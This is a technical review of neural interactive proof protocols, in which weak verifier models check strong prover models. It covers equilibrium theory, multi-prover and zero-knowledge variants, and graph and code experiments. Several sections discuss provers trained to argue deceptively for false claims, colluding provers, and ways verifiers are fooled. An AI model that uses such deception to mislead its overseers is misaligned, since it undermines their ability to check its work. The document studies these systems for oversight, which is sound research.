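The prover knows which claims are true, so it can argue differently for true and false ones. If it replies as well as it can, it minimises its loss, ε_c − ε_s, by arguing as clearly as possible for true claims and as deceptively as possible for false ones. The verifier's loss is then the completeness error under the best honest argument plus the soundness error under the most effective deception, which are the two errors in the definition of a proof system. The verifier therefore belongs to a valid system exactly when its loss against such a prover is below 1.

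The equilibrium is approximate because proof systems with a range of error sums count as valid. A system with an error sum of 0.9 is valid, but a verifier that could reach 0.2 would not choose 0.9 in an exact equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore let each player fall short of its best possible loss by a margin. They set the verifier's margin so that its loss can be anything below 1. The prover's margin is 1 minus the smallest error sum of any valid system, which allows for honest provers that do not try to exploit the verifier's errors.

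The prover's margin is very wide. If a perfect proof system exists, the margin is 1, and a prover facing a perfect verifier could fail to defend some true claim 99% of the time and still count as replying well enough. When Hammond and Adam-Day show that valid systems are equilibria, they check only whether the prover could gain by switching, not how the verifier fares against such provers. The proof supports the theorem for provers that reply as well as they can, but the approximate version needs a tighter argument.

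The prover's loss also means that following the theory in training requires teaching a strong model to deceive a weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in their ethics statement that this could produce models that manipulate people too.

### Minimising worst-case loss from finite data

Theorem 8 describes a good outcome but gives no method for reaching it. One obstacle is that a verifier can learn only from a finite set of labelled examples, which may not include the worst input. Training usually minimises the verifier's average error on these examples.

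Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions under which the usual procedure of minimizing average error on a sample is good enough. First, with enough examples, the worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error over all inputs, whatever strategies the players use. Second, the strategies with the lowest average error on the sample must have a worst error there within some amount ρ of the lowest possible. When both hold, the trained system's worst-case error is very likely to be within about ρ of the best achievable.

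The condition on the sample holds if similar inputs always have similar error rates and no region of inputs is too rare to sample. The proof covers the input space with small balls and uses a sample large enough to include an input from every ball. The worst input then has a neighbour in the sample with nearly the same error rate.

The number of examples this takes grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the error rate changes by at most as much as the input does. By the paper's formula, 66 examples are enough to estimate the worst error to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. For inputs described by ten such numbers instead of one, the formula gives about 280 billion.

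Programs do not meet the condition. Changing a single character can make a correct program faulty, and a verifier that misses the change goes from always right to always wrong.

The condition on average error holds with a useful value of ρ only if bad inputs are common, because a low average rules out a verifier's worst errors only when they would affect a large share of inputs. In the example with 1,000 programs, the blind spot affects one input in a thousand, and the paper's formula gives a ρ of at least 0.999, which is a useless guarantee because no error rate can exceed 1. Hammond and Adam-Day present these conditions only as a rough indication of when a problem is regular enough for ordinary training.

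Hammond and Adam-Day instead add an adversary that searches for the worst inputs. The adversary picks one true claim and one false claim, and its loss falls as the verifier's errors on them rise. The prover and verifier then play on those two claims with the same losses as before, but without having to compute a maximum. They prove that this game has the same equilibria as the original, provided that the verifier commits first, the prover commits second, and the adversary responds to both.

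The adversary looks for a problem that the verifier misjudges, whereas the sneaky prover in the 2024 experiment looks for a misleading argument about a given problem. In the example with 1,000 programs, the adversary would keep submitting the one that always gets through until the verifier learned to reject it.

This remedy requires an adversary that can produce any input and distinguish true claims from false ones. An adversary that writes programs could insert a bug into correct code and run tests to confirm that the code fails, but on questions without an answer key it would have no reliable way to identify which of its claims were false. A trained adversary can also fail to find the worst input, which makes the verifier look safer than it is.

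### Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium

The other obstacle is the order of play. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. If two networks are trained this way at the same time, each update is computed as if the other network were fixed. When the verifier leads, its updates should instead account for the prover's response.

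A small example shows the difference. Let v be how lenient the verifier is and p how much the prover exaggerates. The prover's loss is ½(p − v)², so its best reply is p = v. The verifier's loss is ½(v − 3)² + 2p. If the verifier ignores the prover's reaction, it chooses v = 3, which minimises ½(v − 3)². The prover then chooses p = 3, and the verifier's loss is 6. A verifier that anticipated that the prover would match v would choose v = 1 and have a loss of 4.

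In general, the slope that the leading verifier should follow is

∇_v L^v − ∇_p L^v (∇²_p L^p)⁻¹ ∇_pv L^p

Here L^v and L^p are the verifier's and the prover's losses, and ∇_v and ∇_p are slopes with respect to their parameters. The term ∇_v L^v is the direct effect of changing the verifier. The rest accounts for how the resulting shift in the prover's best reply would affect the verifier's loss. In the small example, the direct slope is v − 3 and the correction is +2, so the total is zero at v = 1.

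The correction is impractical to compute for a large prover, since ∇²_p L^p has one entry for every pair of the prover's parameters. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss a method that needs less computation, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which replaces the inverse of that matrix with the prover's learning rate. The verifier then anticipates only the prover's next step, not its full reply. In the small example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the verifier would settle at 2.8 with a loss of 5.62, which is only a little better than ignoring the prover. LOLA can also fail to settle, although blending it with a related method called LookAhead makes it converge near stable points.

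They also recommend updating the prover faster than the verifier, so that the prover stays close to its best reply as the verifier slowly changes. Fiez and colleagues proved in 2020 that such updates, with the full correction included, are very likely to converge close to a local equilibrium if they start near one. In a local equilibrium, no small change of strategy would help either player, but a large one might. Theorem 8 concerns strategies that no change, small or large, can improve by more than the margin, so a verifier that has converged locally might still be fooled by a very different kind of argument.

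Anil and colleagues did nearly the opposite on one of their toy tasks in 2021, updating the verifier five times for every prover update. This stopped the verifier from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. They also thought the gradients needed for a Stackelberg equilibrium would take too much computation. Every verifier-leading equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so they trained for a Nash equilibrium instead. They then froze the verifier and attacked it to check whether they had found one of the good equilibria. On their other toy task, they increased the number of prover updates once the verifier was doing well, which is closer to what the theory recommends.

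Kirchner and colleagues also came fairly close to the recommended order in 2024, since their prover trained at length against a fixed verifier in each round, but the verifier's training did not account for how the next prover would respond.

Hammond and Adam-Day left some of the more advanced methods out of their experiments. In slides for the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025, they called reaching these equilibria "challenging" and wrote that training algorithms still had much progress to make. Their test results, on graphs and faulty code, therefore show how the protocols perform under ordinary training, not at the theoretical equilibria.

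### What the complexity classes describe

Hammond and Adam-Day compare the protocols by the hardest class of problems each could handle in principle. The number of rounds includes the verifier's decision, and T means there can be many rounds.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adp (2021 game) | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
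| Debate | 2 | 1 | T | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | 1 | T | PSPACE |
| nip with a second prover | 2 | 1 | T | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge nip | 1 | 3 | T | PSPACE |
| Zero-knowledge nip with a second prover | 2 | 3 | T | NEXP |

MA is like NP, except that the verifier may toss coins and has a small chance of error. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the problem. NEXP is larger still and contains problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. The second prover extends the range of problems the verifier can handle, because the two provers cannot talk to each other and the verifier can check their answers against each other. The zero-knowledge versions limit what a verifier learns beyond the answer.

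The entry for nip combines Theorem 8 with the well-known result that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems in PSPACE. It assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power, that the verifier can run any randomised polynomial-time program, and that both players have reached the equilibrium.

Trained networks satisfy none of these assumptions. The prover has limited computing power, and the verifier can use only the strategies that its architecture can express and its training can find. A complexity class also describes how the work grows as problems get longer without limit, so we can't use it to predict how well a network will do on a finite set of problems, which a computer could in principle answer from a stored list. A protocol in a higher class could therefore do worse in practice, for example because its strategies are harder to learn.

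The proofs used in cryptography rest on similar theory but can offer guarantees, because their verifiers follow protocols that have been proved sound. Learned verifiers have no such proof, and Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods should not "be understood as guaranteeing safety" in their current form. They call for a theory based on the abilities of learning systems and the amount of training data rather than on abstract machines.

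## Multi-prover and zero-knowledge variants

Hammond and Adam-Day extend nip in two ways. One version, mnip, adds a second prover so that the verifier can compare the two provers' answers. The other, zk-nip, trains the prover to reveal as little as possible beyond whether the claim is true.

### Questioning two provers separately

The multi-prover idea dates from 1988, when Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, compared two provers to suspects who prepare a joint alibi and are then held in separate rooms and asked questions they could not predict. The provers can agree on a strategy and share a list of random numbers beforehand. Once the questioning starts, neither can contact the other or see the questions the other is asked.

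Suppose two provers claim that four points, each joined to all the others, can be coloured with three colours so that no line connects two points of the same colour. The claim is false, because two of the four points must share a colour. The verifier picks one of the six lines at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both ends. It then asks the second prover for the colour of one of those ends, also chosen at random. It rejects if the first prover names the same colour twice or if the two provers disagree.

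A single prover could name two different colours every time and always pass. But the second prover doesn't know which line the first is describing, so the best it can do is follow a plan that gives each point a colour. In any such plan, at least one line has the same colour at both ends. The verifier picks that line with probability at least 1/6, and the first prover must then either name one colour twice or contradict the plan at one end. The verifier checks that end half the time, so it catches the lie with probability at least 1/12 in each round. The provers pass 50 rounds with probability at most 1.3%. Shared random numbers don't help them, because the argument applies to any plan they use the numbers to choose.

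Ben-Or and colleagues proved that using more than two provers does not extend the range of problems that can be handled, but they did not know whether two provers could handle more problems than one prover could. Later work identified the two-prover class as NEXP, the class to which Hammond and Adam-Day assign mnip.

### Equilibria for a pair of provers

Both provers in mnip have the same loss as the single prover in nip, and soundness must hold against every pair of provers. According to Theorem 11, for any problem that has a valid proof system, the players' strategies form a valid multi-prover system if and only if they are an approximate verifier-leading *correlated* Stackelberg equilibrium.

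Ordinary equilibria are not enough because they only rule out gains from one player changing its strategy alone. Suppose a verifier accepts a program when both provers endorse it and rejects it otherwise, and both provers report that a certain program is faulty. Neither gains by endorsing it alone, because the verifier would still reject the program. If both endorsed it, the verifier would accept the faulty program every time, and a test that considered one prover at a time would miss this.

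In a correlated equilibrium, the provers follow a joint plan that can depend on shared random numbers. The standard definition still considers only one player's changes at a time. But because the provers have the same loss, Hammond and Adam-Day's proof of Theorem 11 treats them as a single player that chooses both strategies. The rest of the proof follows Theorem 8 and has the same very wide margin for the provers.

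### How mnip differs from debate

In debate, the provers are rivals, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, and they must hear each other to do so. Debate fails if they stop competing. In mnip, both provers want the same verdict and are assumed to collude, so neither will expose the other and the verifier has to find lies by comparing their answers. This fails if the provers can communicate, because they can then coordinate what they say.

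A verifier could easily break the isolation between provers, as one of Hammond and Adam-Day's debate transcripts shows. In it, the trained verifier asks one prover for an alternative method "given the explanation about sorting", which the other prover had provided. This is harmless in debate, but in mnip the question would reveal to one prover what the other had said.

### Two copies of one model

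On the code task, both provers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two copies of a model can coordinate without communicating, because they tend to answer the same question in the same way. In theory, soundness holds despite this coordination, because it already allows for any plan the provers could have agreed on beforehand. Soundness requires only that neither prover knows what the verifier asked the other, which developers can arrange by running the copies separately.

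The harder requirement is that no false story can satisfy every question. The colouring test meets it, but ordinary-language questions about code may not. Suppose a program should return the middle value of a list but doesn't sort the list first. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 1 instead of 2. Two copies of the prover could independently answer as if the program did sort, and both would say that it returns 2. To expose them, the verifier would have to check an answer against the code, for example by asking which line does the sorting, and it could do that with one prover.

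The questions must also be hard to predict, and a strong model may be good at guessing what a small one will ask. The verifier never asks both provers the same question in the two mnip transcripts that Hammond and Adam-Day print, one from before training and one from after. They used an automated analysis of the transcripts to check whether provers kept to their roles and quoted accurately, but not whether they contradicted each other. If the verifier rarely cross-examined the provers, that could explain why mnip raised accuracy on code by only about as much as nip did.

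Cross-examination can also penalise honest provers. If each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, asking two provers ten questions each will produce at least one mistake about a third of the time. A verifier that treated every contradiction as a lie could reject many correct programs.

### A proof that gives nothing away

An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the truth of the claim. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a prover shows that two graphs are isomorphic by giving a renaming of the vertices that turns one graph into the other, so the verifier also learns the renaming. Goldreich and colleagues showed that a prover can convince the verifier without revealing it.

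The prover shuffles the names of the first graph's points at random and sends the result. The verifier tosses a coin to choose the first or second graph, then asks for the renaming that turns it into the shuffled one. A prover that knows how the two graphs match can answer either question. If the graphs do not match, the shuffled graph is a copy of at most one of them, so a lying prover passes each round with probability at most 1/2. The prover uses a new shuffle every time, because answers to both questions about the same shuffle would reveal how the two graphs match.

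The verifier sees only a shuffled graph and the renaming that produced it. It could have made both itself by tossing the coin first and then shuffling the corresponding graph. A program that produces such records without the prover's help is a *simulator*. Since its records look just like real ones, the verifier cannot learn anything about the secret from the real ones.

A zero-knowledge proof needs a simulator for every verifier, including dishonest ones. In the earlier protocol for showing that two graphs differ, an honest verifier already knows which graph it shuffled, so it learns only that the graphs differ. But a dishonest verifier could send a graph it had found elsewhere and learn which of the two graphs matches it.

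Hammond and Adam-Day measure how well a simulator does by its statistical distance from the real exchange:

½ Σ |P(m) − Q(m)|

Here P(m) is the probability that the real exchange produces the message sequence m, Q(m) is the probability that the simulator produces it, and the sum runs over all sequences. If a real prover answers "yes" 60% of the time and the simulator 50%, the distance is 0.1. Someone who saw one answer and had to guess its source, with both equally likely, would be right at most 55% of the time. A proof system is zero-knowledge to within ε_k if, for every verifier, there is a simulator whose distance from the real exchange is at most ε_k on all true claims.

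### The zk-nip game

zk-nip adds two players to nip. A second verifier questions the prover and tries to draw out exchanges that the simulator cannot imitate. The simulator sees the problem and its correct answer, but has no access to the prover. If d is the largest statistical distance on any problem, the second verifier's loss is −d and the simulator's is d. The prover's loss is its nip loss plus d.

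A prover can bring d down to zero by always sending the same message, but then it proves nothing. Suppose a helpful prover has a nip loss of 0 and a d of 0.6, while a silent prover gets no claims accepted and has a nip loss of 1 and a d of 0. If training minimises the nip loss plus d times a weight, silence becomes the better strategy once the weight exceeds about 1.7. In their theory, Hammond and Adam-Day avoid this by having the prover minimise its usual loss first and reduce d only among strategies that do equally well on that loss.

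Theorem 12 shows that if a problem has a valid proof system that is zero-knowledge to within ε_k, then any approximate equilibrium in which the original verifier commits first and the prover second is such a system. This is the direction that matters for training. Unlike in Theorems 8 and 11, the converse does not hold. A zero-knowledge system need not be an equilibrium, for instance because the game's second verifier might be asking poor questions and could do better.

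The theorem needs a stricter premise than its wording suggests, because the game measures leakage on both true and false claims, while the usual definition of zero knowledge covers only true ones. On a false claim, the prover's first aim is to deceive the verifier, and the most deceptive argument may be one that no weak simulator could write. A system that leaks nothing about true claims could therefore still have a high d.

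Hammond and Adam-Day also list zk-nip under PSPACE, the same class as nip, but this placement is doubtful if the leakage has to be very small. Ben-Or and colleagues cite results suggesting that a single prover cannot give perfect zero-knowledge proofs, where d is exactly zero, even for all of NP. Goldreich and colleagues found zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP, but they assumed secure encryption. They also required only that no efficient test could distinguish real records from simulated ones, which is a weaker standard than statistical distance.

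### Using the second prover to hide information

The NEXP entry for zk-mnip, which combines the two extensions, is better supported. Ben-Or and colleagues introduced the second prover to make zero-knowledge possible without encryption, and proved that every problem with a two-prover proof also has a two-prover proof that is perfect zero-knowledge.

Their main tool lets the provers fix a bit m and reveal it later. The provers secretly share a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier sends the first prover a random bit c. The first prover replies with m + r modulo 3 if c is 0, and m − r modulo 3 if c is 1. The verifier doesn't know r, so it can't learn anything about m from the reply. To reveal m, the second prover sends r.

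To change the bit, the second prover would have to send a false r that was one higher or one lower, depending on c. It has never seen c, so it succeeds at most half the time, and repeating the procedure makes cheating as unlikely as the verifier wants. If the provers could talk, the first could tell the second what c was, and they could always cheat.

Hammond and Adam-Day give no separate theorem or test results for zk-mnip.

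### The leakage experiment

The only direct measurement of zk-nip is in "Neural Interactive Proofs", on a task that uses pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices. With more weight on d, the term added to the prover's loss, the average difference between the probabilities of real and simulated exchanges generally fell. This suggests that the added term reduces leakage.

This is weak evidence that the method works as intended. The experiment combined the aims using a weight instead of ranking them, so a prover that became less helpful could produce the same trend. Hammond and Adam-Day do not report the verifier's accuracy at each weight, which would help check this. The measured leakage also depends on the two added networks. It will be too low if the second verifier sends poor queries and too high if the simulator is poor.

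Secrecy is difficult in this task because the players' messages only name vertices, so the prover cannot send a whole shuffled graph at once as in the classical proof. In a simple strategy for nip, the verifier names a vertex in one graph and the prover names a similar vertex in the other, but these answers can reveal part of the mapping between the graphs.

Conversations in ordinary language would be even harder, because harmless differences in style count as leakage. Suppose that at 1,000 places in a conversation the prover chooses between two equivalent words, picking the first 55% of the time, while the simulator picks it 50% of the time. The statistical distance is then about 0.89, even though the verifier learns nothing from these choices.

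A limited search found no later work that trains mnip or zk-nip. Recent papers on zero-knowledge and machine learning, such as those covered in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), mostly use cryptography to prove that someone ran or trained a model as stated. These proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model, but not that the answer is right.

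### Protection against copying

Hammond and Adam-Day's practical motive for zk-nip is to prevent people from copying a model by querying it. They also expect that many AI systems will one day query each other, and that the answers could pass on private information or dangerous abilities.

Zero-knowledge protects only the exchange that supports an answer, so zk-nip could at best protect the model's reasoning. The verifier still learns whether each claim is true, and a rival who asks about 10,000 programs gets 10,000 correct labels for training a copy of the model. In the program-checking example, the verifier also receives the strong system's code before the proof begins.

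### Hiding and explaining

The 2024 experiment aimed for solutions that people could follow, which conflicts with the zero-knowledge goal of revealing nothing about the proof. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes a zero-knowledge proof as strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, without any information about that proof. A programmer who received such a proof that some code was faulty would not learn which line to fix. The programmer also could not convince a colleague by showing the record of the exchange, because a simulator could have produced it.

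The conflict depends on what the reader can already do, because a zero-knowledge proof may show the verifier anything the verifier could have worked out alone. In Kim and Lee's library problem, a reader who can multiply and add could write out 42 + 126 = 168 after learning that 168 is correct, so the explanation reveals nothing new. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes a similar point about its examples of human review.

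The aims of helping the reader and preserving zero knowledge conflict when an explanation contains a step the reader could not have found, which is also when the reader most needs the explanation. Roytburg and colleagues' transfer utility gives high scores to reasoning that helps a weak model solve problems it would otherwise fail. Perfectly zero-knowledge reasoning would help that model no more than being told whether the proposed answer was right.

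## Testing the protocols on graphs and on faulty code

Hammond and Adam-Day compared their protocols with earlier ones on two tasks. In one, small neural networks decide whether two graphs match. In the other, language models decide whether a Python program correctly implements its description. The single-prover protocol, nip, did well on both. But the graph task suits nip for reasons that have little to do with the theory, and part of nip's lead on code came from a training method that limited the performance of the verifier working alone.

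### A verifier with limited sight

In the graph task, the claim to prove is that two graphs are isomorphic. Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points, half of them isomorphic, and kept a fifth for testing. The players can only name points in their messages.

The verifier's graph neural network has two layers, and the prover's has five. Each layer can carry out at most one round of the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a standard procedure for comparing graphs, so the verifier is limited to two rounds. The test gives every point the same label, then repeatedly replaces each label with one that records the point's old label and those of its neighbours. After one round, a label shows how many neighbours the point has, and after two, it also shows how many neighbours each of those has. If two graphs end up with different collections of labels, they cannot be isomorphic.

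Of the non-isomorphic pairs, 10% differ after one round, 20% after two, and the remaining 70% only later or never. A lone verifier that accepted every pair it couldn't tell apart would correctly classify all the isomorphic pairs and 30% of the others, or 65% overall. It might do better by guessing from the type of graph, because only half of the isomorphic pairs reuse graphs from the non-isomorphic pairs.

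The prover and verifier learned separately by reinforcement learning, in ten runs with different random seeds. Verifiers using nip learned to "near-perfectly classify valid instances", which probably refers to the pairs that are isomorphic. Performance did not improve with the one-message game from 2021, with debate or with the two-prover protocol mnip.

Hammond and Adam-Day also varied the size of the verifier under nip. The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn to use its answers. This is the best evidence in either experiment that interaction can extend a weak verifier's abilities. The benefit depended on enough data, since accuracy jumped when the data set reached about 10,000 pairs, the size used in the main comparison.

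### The strategy and why it favours nip

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute nip's success to a simple strategy. The verifier names a random point in one graph, and if the prover can name a similar point in the other, the graphs are probably isomorphic.

A smaller example shows how this could help a two-layer verifier. Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Every point has two neighbours, so the Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot tell the graphs apart. The verifier names a point in the hexagon, and a lying prover has to name a point in one of the triangles. The neighbours of the prover's point are connected to each other, but the neighbours of the verifier's point are not. If the verifier's network treats the named points as marked, two layers are enough to detect the difference.

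The strategy is impossible in the one-message game, where the verifier can't query the prover. But that game fails here only because its message is too short to contain the whole renaming of the points. The task therefore doesn't test nip's theoretical advantage, which concerns problems without short certificates.

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the second prover in debate and mnip makes the strategy harder to learn. An mnip verifier could ignore one prover and question the other exactly as in nip, so mnip's failure must come from training. Of the four protocols, mnip can in theory handle the hardest problems, but it did not improve on a task that nip nearly solved.

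### Planting bugs in correct programs

The code task uses APPS, a public collection of 10,000 programming problems with human-written solutions and automatic tests. Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions to each problem and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, add a subtle bug to one of them. They kept the altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The final data set has 4,877 problems, each with one correct and one faulty program. They set aside a tenth of it for testing.

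The median edit distance between the original and faulty programs was seven single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. In one example, a counter that should reset at 4 resets at 5.

GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In nip, the prover is told to get the program accepted whether or not it is correct. The verifier is told about this instruction and that half the programs have a bug. It asks one question at a time, up to a limit, and then replies only "accept" or "reject". Nobody runs the program during the exchange.

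GPT-4o-mini had to find bugs that the same model had introduced, which may be easier or harder than finding human mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day do not report how often GPT-4o could find the bugs alone, although their theory assumes that the prover can solve the problem.

Answers are harder to check in the code task than in the graph task. In one nip conversation after training, the verifier asks whether a program gives the right output for a list with a single element, and the prover says it does. After three other questions and similar assurances, the verifier accepts. The verifier can learn something from such an answer only by comparing it with the code.

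### Training on successful conversations

Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models with expert iteration, in which a model learns from its own successes. In each round, the models converse about a new tenth of the data, and each model then trains on the conversations that earned it a positive reward. The verifier earns one when it gives the right verdict, and the nip prover earns one when the verifier accepts the program, even if the program is faulty.

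Training ran for eight rounds. As in the 2024 OpenAI experiment, the models restarted from their original state each round and trained on examples from all rounds so far.

### The gain of about 11%

Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip improved accuracy the most, by "around 11%". Hammond and Adam-Day do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the verifier trained alone had an accuracy of 60%, an 11-point gain would raise it to 71%, and an 11% relative gain to about 67%. The test set has roughly 975 programs, which gives a single accuracy score a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of either size.

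Accuracy counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs together, so Hammond and Adam-Day also measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts. The lone verifier and the debate verifier had high precision relative to their recall because they seldom accepted anything. The made-up verifiers below, which each judge 100 correct and 100 faulty programs, show why the distinction matters.

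| Verifier | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 30 | 5 | 86% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Willing | 70 | 22 | 76% | 70% | 74% |

The willing verifier is 11.5 points more accurate but accepts more than four times as many faulty programs, so it could be the worse choice for someone who wants to keep bugs out.

Hammond and Adam-Day say that nip and mnip have a lower false negative rate and a high true positive rate. A lower false negative rate always means a higher true positive rate, because every correct program is either accepted (a true positive) or rejected (a false negative). Soundness depends on false positives (faulty programs that are accepted), which they don't mention when explaining the result.

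### Wrong ten times out of ten

Hammond and Adam-Day approximated worst-case performance by running the trained models ten times on each test program and counting the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier alone, and mnip did best.

The measure rewards inconsistency, which is a serious flaw. A verifier that tossed a coin would score almost perfectly, because the probability of it misjudging a given program ten times in a row is only 1 in 1,024. After training, the lone verifier was nearly always right or nearly always wrong about each program, so most of its mistakes counted against it. Verifiers that hold conversations may have scored better partly because the conversations varied from run to run, and their verdicts varied too.

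Some inconsistency is useful, because the majority verdict of many runs can correct it. But this works only for programs that the verifier judges correctly more than half the time, and counting the programs it misjudges in all ten runs doesn't show how many meet that condition. The count also misses many dangerous programs. A program that fools the verifier 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of fooling it in all ten runs.

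### Why verifiers learned to reject

The lone verifier accepted few programs even before training, despite extensive work on its instructions. Debate verifiers also accepted few at first, and expert iteration made both kinds accept even fewer. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this decline to keeping only correct verdicts for training. The reluctant verifier in the table correctly accepts 30 programs and correctly rejects 95, so 76% of its training examples are rejections even though half the programs are correct.

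That cannot be the full explanation. Acceptances make up 24% of the correct verdicts but only 17.5% of all verdicts this verifier gave, so the rule by itself would make it slightly more likely to accept. Fine-tuning must have added to the problem, perhaps because a model that can't distinguish correct programs from faulty ones defaults to the most common verdict.

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that in debate, the prover arguing for rejection has the easier job because it needs to point to only one bug, whereas its opponent has to defend every line.

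A debate from before training shows that the verifier can reject a program even when the alleged bug isn't real. The program has to produce a list for which the average of certain medians lies within 1 of a given number, N. The prover arguing for rejection takes N = 4 and lists ten medians as evidence that the average might fall outside the range from 3 to 5. Those medians average 4.4, which is inside the range, but the verifier still rejects the program.

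These biases may explain why nip beat debate on code. Hammond and Adam-Day cite two 2024 studies, by Kenton and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues, that favoured debate over a single prover.

### What remains after stabilised training

Hammond and Adam-Day address the problem with "stabilised" expert iteration, which changes only the verifier's training. In each round, they keep every conversation in a set-aside portion and replace the verifier's verdict with the correct one. This portion starts at 80% and shrinks steadily to zero. For the reluctant verifier in the table, this method would raise the share of acceptances in the first round's training examples from 24% to about 46%.

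The change greatly reduced the drift towards rejection. It also made the lone verifier much more accurate, probably because its training became close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from programs paired with the right labels. The interactive protocols' accuracy changed only slightly, rising for some and falling for others.

The original 11-point lead therefore overstates how much interaction contributes. If the new training raises the lone verifier's accuracy by g points and changes a protocol's accuracy by c, the lead becomes 11 + c − g. Since g is large and c is small, most of the lead could disappear. Hammond and Adam-Day do not state g, or claim that nip and mnip remained more accurate than the lone verifier under the new training.

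The evidence from programs that were always misjudged is stronger. Stabilised training improved every protocol on this measure, especially debate, while the lone verifier was still nearly always right or nearly always wrong about each program. The protocols probably kept an advantage here, though it may again be partly due to inconsistent verdicts.

An untrained verifier was also more accurate at all three APPS difficulty levels when it could question the prover. Expert iteration can't have caused that difference, but the lone verifier's initial reluctance might have. It may also be that any written analysis of the code helps, whoever writes it. Hammond and Adam-Day do not report a test in which the lone verifier writes its own analysis of the same length before deciding.

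### The distance from the theory

Theorem 8 concerns a verifier that minimises its worst-case loss and anticipates the prover's best reply. Neither experiment trained the verifier to do this. Both rewarded average success, with no adversary searching for the inputs the verifier judged worst. On graphs, the players learned independently, without the correction that accounts for the prover's reply. On code, Hammond and Adam-Day did not use reinforcement learning, which they acknowledge would have been closer to the theory.

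They also do not report freezing the finished verifier and training a new prover to fool it, as both the 2021 and the 2024 teams did. Their results therefore show only how the verifier performs against the prover it trained with, while soundness must hold against every prover.

The theory also sets a much stricter standard than reducing the number of programs that are always misjudged, because a single such program makes the proof system invalid. Reducing that number is still useful in practice.

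Neither experiment had human participants, so the code results can't show whether training made the provers' explanations easier for a programmer to check, which was the most notable finding of the 2024 experiment.

### Later use of the code

Hammond and Adam-Day released their code so that others could test new protocols and tasks. In April 2025, they planned to try new training algorithms and study the effects of scale.

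At least some of that work began. The project's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists dozens of provers from July and August 2025, based on Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-32B. Their file names suggest that they were made for the code task, using both nip and debate. The names also include direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs over the worse one. Unlike expert iteration, this method uses failures as well as successes. The model list includes no results.

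Use of the code by other researchers is harder to find. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which trains a verifier to judge reasoning as a fixed model writes it, cites the Oxford framework as a generalisation of the 2021 game. Zhang and colleagues cite the framework for its theory of equilibria. Neither appears to use the code.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) also uses graphs, with language-model agents as provers, but they must prove the opposite claim, that two graphs are not isomorphic. It tests them on seven specially constructed pairs. One construction starts from two well-known 16-point graphs. Every point in both graphs has six neighbours, so the Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot tell them apart. The prover must commit to a message before the verifier draws the random numbers used to check it, and the verifier follows a fixed procedure instead of learning one.

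## Self-proving models and the theory of learning a verifier

A fixed verifier can be proved sound, unlike a learned one. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) kept the verifier fixed and trained only the prover. The first version appeared in May 2024, two months before OpenAI's paper, and they have since revised it. Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote the 1989 paper that introduced interactive proofs.

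For many tasks nobody knows how to write a verifier, so the verifier has to learn from examples. Recent theory gives the number of examples the verifier needs, which can rise from a few thousand to hundreds of millions if it must never accept a faulty argument.

### A proof with every answer

A model's accuracy is an average over many inputs, so even if a model is right 99% of the time, its user cannot tell whether a given answer is correct. A self-proving model answers a question x with y and then tries to convince a verifier V that y is correct. V is an ordinary program that runs a fixed interactive proof.

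No prover can make V accept an incorrect answer with probability greater than s, the soundness error. Some honest prover can always get correct answers accepted, but the trained model may do worse than that prover. Amit and colleagues measure the model's performance by its *Verifiability*, the probability that V accepts the model's answer to a randomly drawn question. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β.

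Soundness holds for every input, but the model's success rate β is only an average over inputs. Since V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a β-self-proving model must answer correctly at least β − s of the time. If β = 96% and s = 1%, the model is correct at least 95% of the time.

Self-proving models need no sneaky prover. In a prover–verifier game, a weak sneaky prover leaves undiscovered gaps in the verifier. Here, poor training produces a model whose proofs fail, which is inconvenient but does not mislead the user. But as Hammond and Adam-Day point out, a person has to design the verifier and the proof system, whereas nip's verifier learns its protocol.

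### Certifying that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18

Amit and colleagues tested the method on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. The prover sends its answer y and two integers, called Bézout coefficients. The verifier multiplies each input by its coefficient, adds the results, and accepts if the sum equals y and y divides both inputs.

For 12 and 18, the coefficients −1 and 1 certify the answer 6:

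−1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6

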